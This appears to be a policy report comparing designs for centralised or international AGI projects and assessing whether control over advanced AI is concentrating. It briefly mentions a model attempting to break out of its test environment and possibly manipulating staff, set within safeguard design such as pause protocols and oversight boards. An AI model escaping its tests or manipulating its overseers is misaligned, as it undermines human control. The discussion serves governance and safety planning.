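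The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. Laboratories use similar methods, so if those methods are safe at one company, they are more likely to be safe at the others, and the total risk is below 23%. More projects also mean more attempts to find a reliable way of controlling AI, and any company that found one could share it with the rest. The risk also depends on whether well-behaved AI systems could contain one that was out of control. If attacking is much easier than defending, a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

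A compromise would limit the central project to pre-training, the most expensive stage, and safety testing. The project would license its models to several competing companies, which would refine them and sell access. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a version of this themselves. Nobody would race to do the largest training runs, and customers could still choose between suppliers. If the law also barred the project from selling products, it could not spend monopoly profits on political influence.

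However, the project would still hold the most capable weights. To test a model properly, the project's staff would also have to do some post-training, since post-training changes how a model behaves. They would therefore have a powerful system that they could use themselves, even if the law forbade it. The companies could also keep racing in post-training, where developers now make many of their improvements.

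Some supporters argue that centralisation is coming anyway because training costs keep rising. Hadshar and Davidson reply that higher costs mean fewer projects but not necessarily one. If AGI cost $500 billion to develop and brought in $1.2 trillion, two companies could each develop it, split the revenue and make a profit of $100 billion apiece. A government that wanted more control could also hire companies as defence contractors without merging them.

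### An Intelsat for AGI

An international project would spread control among governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the most detailed design, including a draft treaty. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. OpenAI welcomed "the AGI era" in September with a model that falls well short of this definition.

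The design borrows from Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite communications network. Eleven countries founded it in 1964, and the United States held about 61% of the shares at first. Members voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and received a financial return. American dominance declined after permanent agreements replaced the provisional ones in 1973. MacAskill's treaty would also be provisional, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

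The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chipmaking. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

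The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside it, and would have to let inspectors verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill wants this monopoly so that the project can slow down when AI begins to improve itself rapidly, since even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

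Countries that stayed out but accepted the training limit and did not attack members would get part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke these conditions would lose all trade related to AI. Only members could buy frontier chips.

Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, enough to make most decisions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The design reserves 10% for countries in good standing. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

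The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the founders' separate agreement. This could remove the main limit on American power. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to make even major decisions alone. The draft provides no court to hear disputes, and members would vote on how to enforce the treaty and on whether a country was in good standing.

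MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the key to the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them, using a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each person knows one other point on the line. Any two people can find the secret by combining their points, while one point alone reveals nothing about it. Requiring six countries means replacing the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. The safeguard is weaker once the model is in use, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it.

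The United States would have to accept all this despite leading the field. MacAskill argues that it would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to sell to China instead. He concedes that such threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all influence over it. The United States might still refuse the shutdown switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

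MacAskill tentatively prefers this design to an American government project, regulated companies or a project led by the United Nations. But he has become more doubtful since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only modestly, and that companies will solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would make a monopoly less necessary.

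### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people, pension funds and governments everywhere buy shares in them, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). The host government, probably the United States, would regulate these companies and could block a dangerous product or halt development until a company met certain standards. It would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares.

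Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In one example, anyone may buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that have agreed to a framework for responsible AI may buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. Investors from other countries could therefore receive a large part of the profits but have little control.

The model can involve one company or several. The version with several is close to the present situation, and Bostrom does not favour either. To leave only one company, the government could refuse licences to all others, suspend antitrust enforcement and allow the chosen company to buy its competitors.

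Bostrom prefers this model to nationalisation partly because the law already protects shareholders, and courts and investors know how it works. A new public body would have to earn the same trust during a crisis. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company, and rival governments a reason to invest in it instead of sabotaging it. Because most of the arrangement already exists, it could start immediately and without huge sums of public money.

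Bostrom also argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned a nationalised project in equal shares and foreigners owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it would be 0.90 to 0.92 under worldwide share ownership.

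This is a fair point against the idea that a national project would represent humanity, but both figures describe extreme inequality. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and someone with no savings would have no shares under either system. The comparison is also about ownership, while an American voter might care more about being able to remove the people in charge. Bostrom replies that democratic control of a secret project is far from certain. Vice President Harry Truman did not learn about the Manhattan Project until Franklin Roosevelt died.

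The model depends on the host government keeping its promise. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where the host government could not easily seize them. Those in the United States would run only while enough countries kept sending a coded approval. But a government can hurt foreign investors without taking their shares. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off every foreign user within hours, and a foreign shareholder could not have prevented it.

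### A European CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a public European AI laboratory in its 2024 report *CERN for AI: The EU's Seat at the Table* (Juijn and colleagues). The laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, and non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland could take part. The report estimated the cost at about €30–35 billion over three years, much of it for computing power. The laboratory would pool Europe's efforts but would not stop American or Chinese companies from building AGI first.

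The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that the conditions in which governments founded CERN do not hold for AI. CERN's history provides considerable support for his argument. Twelve European countries signed its convention in 1953 to do research that no company wanted to pay for. The convention requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to make its results generally available. A frontier AI laboratory would compete with rich companies for staff, its models would have military uses, and publishing all its results could be dangerous.

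CERN also works slowly. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started in 2008. An AI laboratory that took a quarter as long to build its first data centre would open with outdated chips. Still, CERN shows that European governments can pay for an expensive shared facility for decades, which may be the most useful part of the comparison for the plan's supporters.

Bostrom adds that espionage would be hard to prevent in a laboratory with staff from many countries. He also doubts that any version that is feasible now would be large enough to gain a commanding lead.

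The EU has adopted the "CERN for AI" label more than the proposal itself. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a new public-private investment programme to a CERN for AI. The programme included €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2025 the Commission started a €107 million pilot to support AI in science, and in January 2026 the member states approved the legal changes the gigafactories needed. These decisions give researchers and companies more computing power, but they do not create a joint laboratory to build frontier models.

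### Seven safety features for a government project

If the US government did take over AGI development, the project's internal rules would matter as much as its ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether this should happen, but proposes seven features that would make it less dangerous:

| Feature | What the project would do |
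|---|---|
| Information escalation | Require technical teams to report dangerous capabilities, and protect staff who raise concerns |
| Pause protocols | Let staff stop a training run, and demand evidence of safety before it continues |
| Board oversight | Give a civilian board of experts legal power to block major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check that staff follow the rules, and have a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe |
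| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or a coup |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey a future limit on AI |
| Automated research plan | Set limits on the research that AI systems may do and on how far they may speed it up |

The list draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how many experts took part or what they disagreed about, so the interviews are weak evidence of a consensus. The case for the features comes mostly from how other dangerous industries work.

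The pause protocol, for example, resembles the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. An engineer who sees a model in training try to break out of its test environment would ask a designated senior colleague to stop the run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, so the model cannot manipulate them. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours. A spy could abuse this power to delay the project, but only briefly, because longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

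To resume, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe. The board would also vote on safety cases before and after pre-training, before staff use a model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems. A supermajority would have to agree each time. Congress would need to give the board this authority. Perhaps the closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members set binding policy on reactor safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an example of how to choose expert members, but it has less power because the Department of Energy can reject its recommendations, though it must respond to them.

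The separation between teams is meant to avoid repeating a mistake from the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the people who assess China's progress apart from those building AGI, who might want a reason to hurry. The verification project would also be separate, so it could work with other countries without exposing the models.

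The automated research plan may be the hardest to carry out. If AI made the project's research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that AGI would be delayed by limits on speed and by safety cases, which nobody yet knows how to write for much more advanced models. A president who had founded the project to beat China might not accept the delay.

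The features deal mainly with accidents and misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse largely excludes concentration of power from the proposal's scope, apart from recommending plans for responding to an attempted coup, so the project would still face Hadshar and Davidson's main objection. The project might also leave companies little choice about joining. Under a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the president could direct so much computing power to it that nobody else could train a frontier model, although it is disputed whether the courts and Congress would allow this.

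### How the designs compare

| | Speed | Security | Accountability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government project | Could combine existing laboratories' chips, but bureaucracy and pauses would slow it | Government protection, but one very valuable target | President, Congress and perhaps an expert board | Likeliest if Washington treats AGI as an emergency |
| Intelsat for AGI | Needs a treaty first, then trains larger models | No single country should be able to unlock the weights, but more countries are involved | Member governments, with the United States dominant | Washington must accept limits on its control |
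| CERN for AI | Starts behind the leading companies | Hard to vet an international staff | Member governments | Needs European money but no agreement from rivals |
| Open Global Investment | Companies continue much as they do now | Company security under government rules | Shareholders, regulators and courts | Closest to the present system |

The designs also conflict in their details. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks to prevent theft, which rules out a remote shutdown device. Bostrom's coded approvals need some connection to the outside, and so would MacAskill's switches if foreign leaders had to use them remotely. A project's designers therefore have to decide whether protecting it from foreign spies matters more than guarding against its host government.

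Better evidence could settle several disagreements. The case for a monopoly is much stronger if AI will soon improve itself very quickly, because the leader would then need time to stop and check. Evidence about how well the government can protect several companies, and how much China could speed up, would also change the comparison. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the rest of their argument and still want a single project.

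Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Some people would accept a higher risk of dictatorship to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and others would not. The designs also distribute influence and profits by different principles. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would own nothing in an American government project. MacAskill's design, which reserves some equity for countries in good standing and bases half of that reserve on population, would give India about 0.9% of the equity. Under Bostrom's model, India would own whatever share its government and citizens could afford to buy.

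## Whether control over advanced AI is concentrating

A single AGI project would put nearly all control over advanced AI in one place. Several companies and governments now share that control. Whether it is concentrating depends on the measure, because the number of frontier developers, the ownership of computing power, the availability of comparable open-weight models and governments' power over releases can show different trends.

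### The number of frontier developers

No agreed line separates a frontier developer from a close follower, so any count depends on the cut-off. The AI newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models. On 23 October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed the latest scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Counting the developers within five points of the leader also gives four, three American and one Chinese.

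Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Under the same cut-off, Moonshot no longer made the count, although its model had not got worse. Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models in November, and occasional changes to the index's tests may explain part of the difference. The count seems to have stayed at three or four, but that is weak evidence for a trend.

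### Who owns the computing power

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch combines chipmakers' sales figures with company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and converts each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. The data do not cover every owner, and a chip's peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful it is.

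Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, hardly appear as owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates what the leading developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
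|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips then in operation at the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, or 12 million if data centres take longer to install them. The five developers therefore used about 38% to 51% of the total. The rest ran advertising systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models, among other things.

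That share is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing at these rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, according to the same analysis. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the two companies cannot keep outgrowing their suppliers indefinitely, and spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

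Renting also gives some suppliers power over their competitors. Google supplies chips to Anthropic and also sells a rival model. In the spring Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A cloud company that refused to renew such a contract could slow a rival down more than most regulators could, although it would lose a very large customer.

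### How far behind open-weight models are

The availability of open-weight models makes control less concentrated. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models on 3 December, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

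| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These figures do not show a steady trend in either direction. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind that day, so an organisation that avoids Chinese models has to wait about three months longer.

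Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how a model will perform on unfamiliar work.

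All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. As Raschka points out, the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, its real lead is three months longer than the published gap.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. It published the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had promised. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model from everyone during those twelve days, but nobody can now that the weights are public.

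Moonshot tried to limit one danger in advance by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The model it published still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's report in October. As with Mythos, general programming skill probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Leaving material out of training is more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still does not get the missing knowledge. But a user with the right data can train that knowledge back in, so leaving it out makes misuse harder but does not prevent it.

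In October, Epoch AI reported that another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Earlier that month, Epoch AI had ranked the model first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities, level with the best closed models of March or April. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale. These dates suggest that restricting a closed model provides months of protection rather than years, though they do not prove that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, which the public could not use.

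### Why a gap of three months can matter

The same gap in days between the leading model and its rivals can mean a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster. On the Progress Index, the best closed model went from about 323 points on 9 June to about 337 on 1 September, a gain of 14 points in 84 days. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 368 on 9 November, a gain of 31 points in 69 days. A developer 90 days behind would trail by 15 points at the first pace and 40 at the second. Two intervals are too few to establish an acceleration, and a point may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

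The effect would be stronger if AI sped up AI research. Suppose the leader's models improve by 1, 2, 4 and 8 points in successive quarters, and a follower makes the same gains one quarter later. The leader's advantage grows from 1 point after the first quarter to 2, 4 and then 8, even though the follower stays three months behind, so the time lag alone would not show the widening gap.

Some uses of a lead also take very little time. A model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws can give its owner access to other people's systems within days, and that access may last after everyone else has a similar model. Defenders often need more than three months to repair such flaws, as the backlog from Project Glasswing suggests. A three-month lead hardly matters in fields that adopt technology more slowly. A hospital that needs two years to approve and install a new system loses little by starting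 with a model three months behind the leading one.

### Cheaper to run, more expensive to lead

Models of a given ability are rapidly getting cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In that study, the cost of using the cheapest model that could reach a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

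The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, exclusive control over a given capability is valuable but short-lived.

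Buyers may not notice a 13-fold saving. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and estimated that prices, adjusted for the models' quality, fell by about half each year. But the cost per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens to reason before they answer. Epoch AI measures the lowest price of matching an older result, whereas Zhu tracks what the market charges, and many customers pay for the newest model and let it reason for longer.

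Both concern the cost of running models, so neither implies that training a new leader is getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but a company that wants to compete for first place needs sums of this size. Reaching the top ten costs far less. The South Korean start-up Motif did it with about $15 million of computing.

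Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight developers cannot count on winning customers by price, because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This contradicts the common view that cheaper models are good news for challengers. The point is fair about sales but has less bearing on control, because a customer with downloaded weights is protected from a shutdown even if a closed model would have been cheaper.

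### Government power over releases

On paper, governments have gained a great deal of control over AI releases in under five years. No index measures this control, so the best available measure is a count of legal powers. At the start of 2022, China, the European Union and the United States had no rules written for generative AI models. By December 2026, China required approval before a public launch, and the European Commission could restrict or recall a model. The United States had a voluntary review and a disputed export power that it had used once, in June.

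The three governments have used this power unevenly. Washington has not publicly repeated the June order, even for the stronger models of the autumn, and the Commission has not yet recalled a model. All three have also left open-weight releases comparatively free. Their power over closed models is therefore growing, but a larger share of what those models can do becomes available a few months later in open-weight models, which no government can recall.

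### Forecasts of centralisation

The best-known forecast of a government takeover comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, perhaps through something like defence contracts, rather than simply be seized by the state. The prediction covers both nationalisation in a loose sense and a merger of the leading projects. He gave no probability, and the deadline has not passed.

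*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario with two endings. In one, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. In both, the United States and China later make a deal, negotiated largely by their AI systems. The scenario is meant as a concrete picture of what could happen, so its dates are not probability estimates either. Neither work forecasts a mandatory licensing law.

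A numerical forecast would be useful only if it defined the event, and recent cases show how hard that is:

- **Nationalisation.** South Korea plans to buy shares in a company that would build its frontier model. Some people would call that nationalisation and others an investment.
- **Mandatory licensing.** The June order to Anthropic and China's filing system both made companies get permission, but neither is a general licensing law for frontier models.
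- **A US-China agreement.** In November 2024 the two countries' presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A forecaster would have to decide whether a statement like that counts, or only a treaty with inspections.
- **A merger of leading projects.** SpaceX has bought xAI, and Anthropic rents that company's chips, but the two still train competing models.

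Past events are also a poor basis for estimating probabilities. The American government changed its position on AI exports several times in two years, and a single serious accident could change it again. A forecast of mandatory licensing made in May 2026, before the June order, would have looked out of date within weeks. The public record does not support a precise probability for any of the four.

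### Three readings of the trend

Some analysts expect AI research automation to widen the leaders' advantage. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses its strongest models for its own research before outsiders can buy them, which helps it build the next ones sooner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) similarly warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that one project could end up with far more capable systems than everybody else. On this view, the present gap of a few months is a poor guide to future gaps because it arose when people still did most of the research. A few companies also hold a growing share of chips, which supports this view because automated researchers need computing power both to operate and to run experiments.

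Others expect advanced AI capabilities to spread quickly. In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. They concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its models or offered better services around them. Distillation and published research help followers catch up, and falling costs let more people use the models they produce. However, this evidence is about how quickly old capabilities spread, so it does not show that followers can ever take the lead.

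*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) takes a position between these two, describing open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. It expects companies to use open models increasingly for repetitive work, while closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. In its view, the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. Open-weight developers give away their main product and still need someone to fund the next one.

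Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much the race between models will determine. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They also ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient.

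Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on aligning those models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. In cybersecurity, for example, that would mean repairing software faster, which helps whether an attacker uses a stolen model, a downloaded one or none at all. Resilience offers less protection against a coup, where the danger comes from the people who control the best systems and perhaps the institutions too.

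The evidence so far suggests that existing AI capabilities are spreading, while the means of producing new ones are concentrating. Whether concentration eventually outweighs this spread depends largely on how much research AI can do by itself. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of automated research seriously and are testing it. They argue that most evaluations use tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI reported in November that it had tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results are evidence against fully automated research today, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up, because a model that cannot replace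 a researcher may still save one many hours.

### What would tell the readings apart

Several observations over the next year or two would favour one reading over the others:

| What to watch | If automation widens the lead | If capabilities diffuse rapidly | If institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in ability between the best closed and open-weight models | Grows, even if the gap in days does not | Stays small or shrinks | Could go either way |
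| AI agents' open-ended research | Experts start to accept it | Followers' agents do it nearly as well as the leaders' | Remains much weaker than results on easily checked tasks |
| Models kept inside the company | Increasingly far ahead of those on sale | Only slightly ahead | Matter less than how organisations use the models on sale |
| Time from a new capability to widespread effects | Shortens sharply | Shortens where access was the obstacle | Stays long, even where access is cheap |

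Chip rental prices would also be informative. If the leaders could turn computing power into research much more productively than anyone else, they would be willing to outbid other users, and smaller developers would find it harder to rent chips. Epoch AI reported that rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 and thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. But ordinary demand from customers would also raise prices, so interpreting the rise requires knowing how much computing power goes to research.

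Outsiders can track most of these indicators, but not the gap between the models a company sells and those it keeps, which matters most to the first reading. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to see this gap. If they could publish even a rough figure, such as how many months the best internal model is ahead of the best one on sale, that would do more to settle the disagreement than another comparison of public models.
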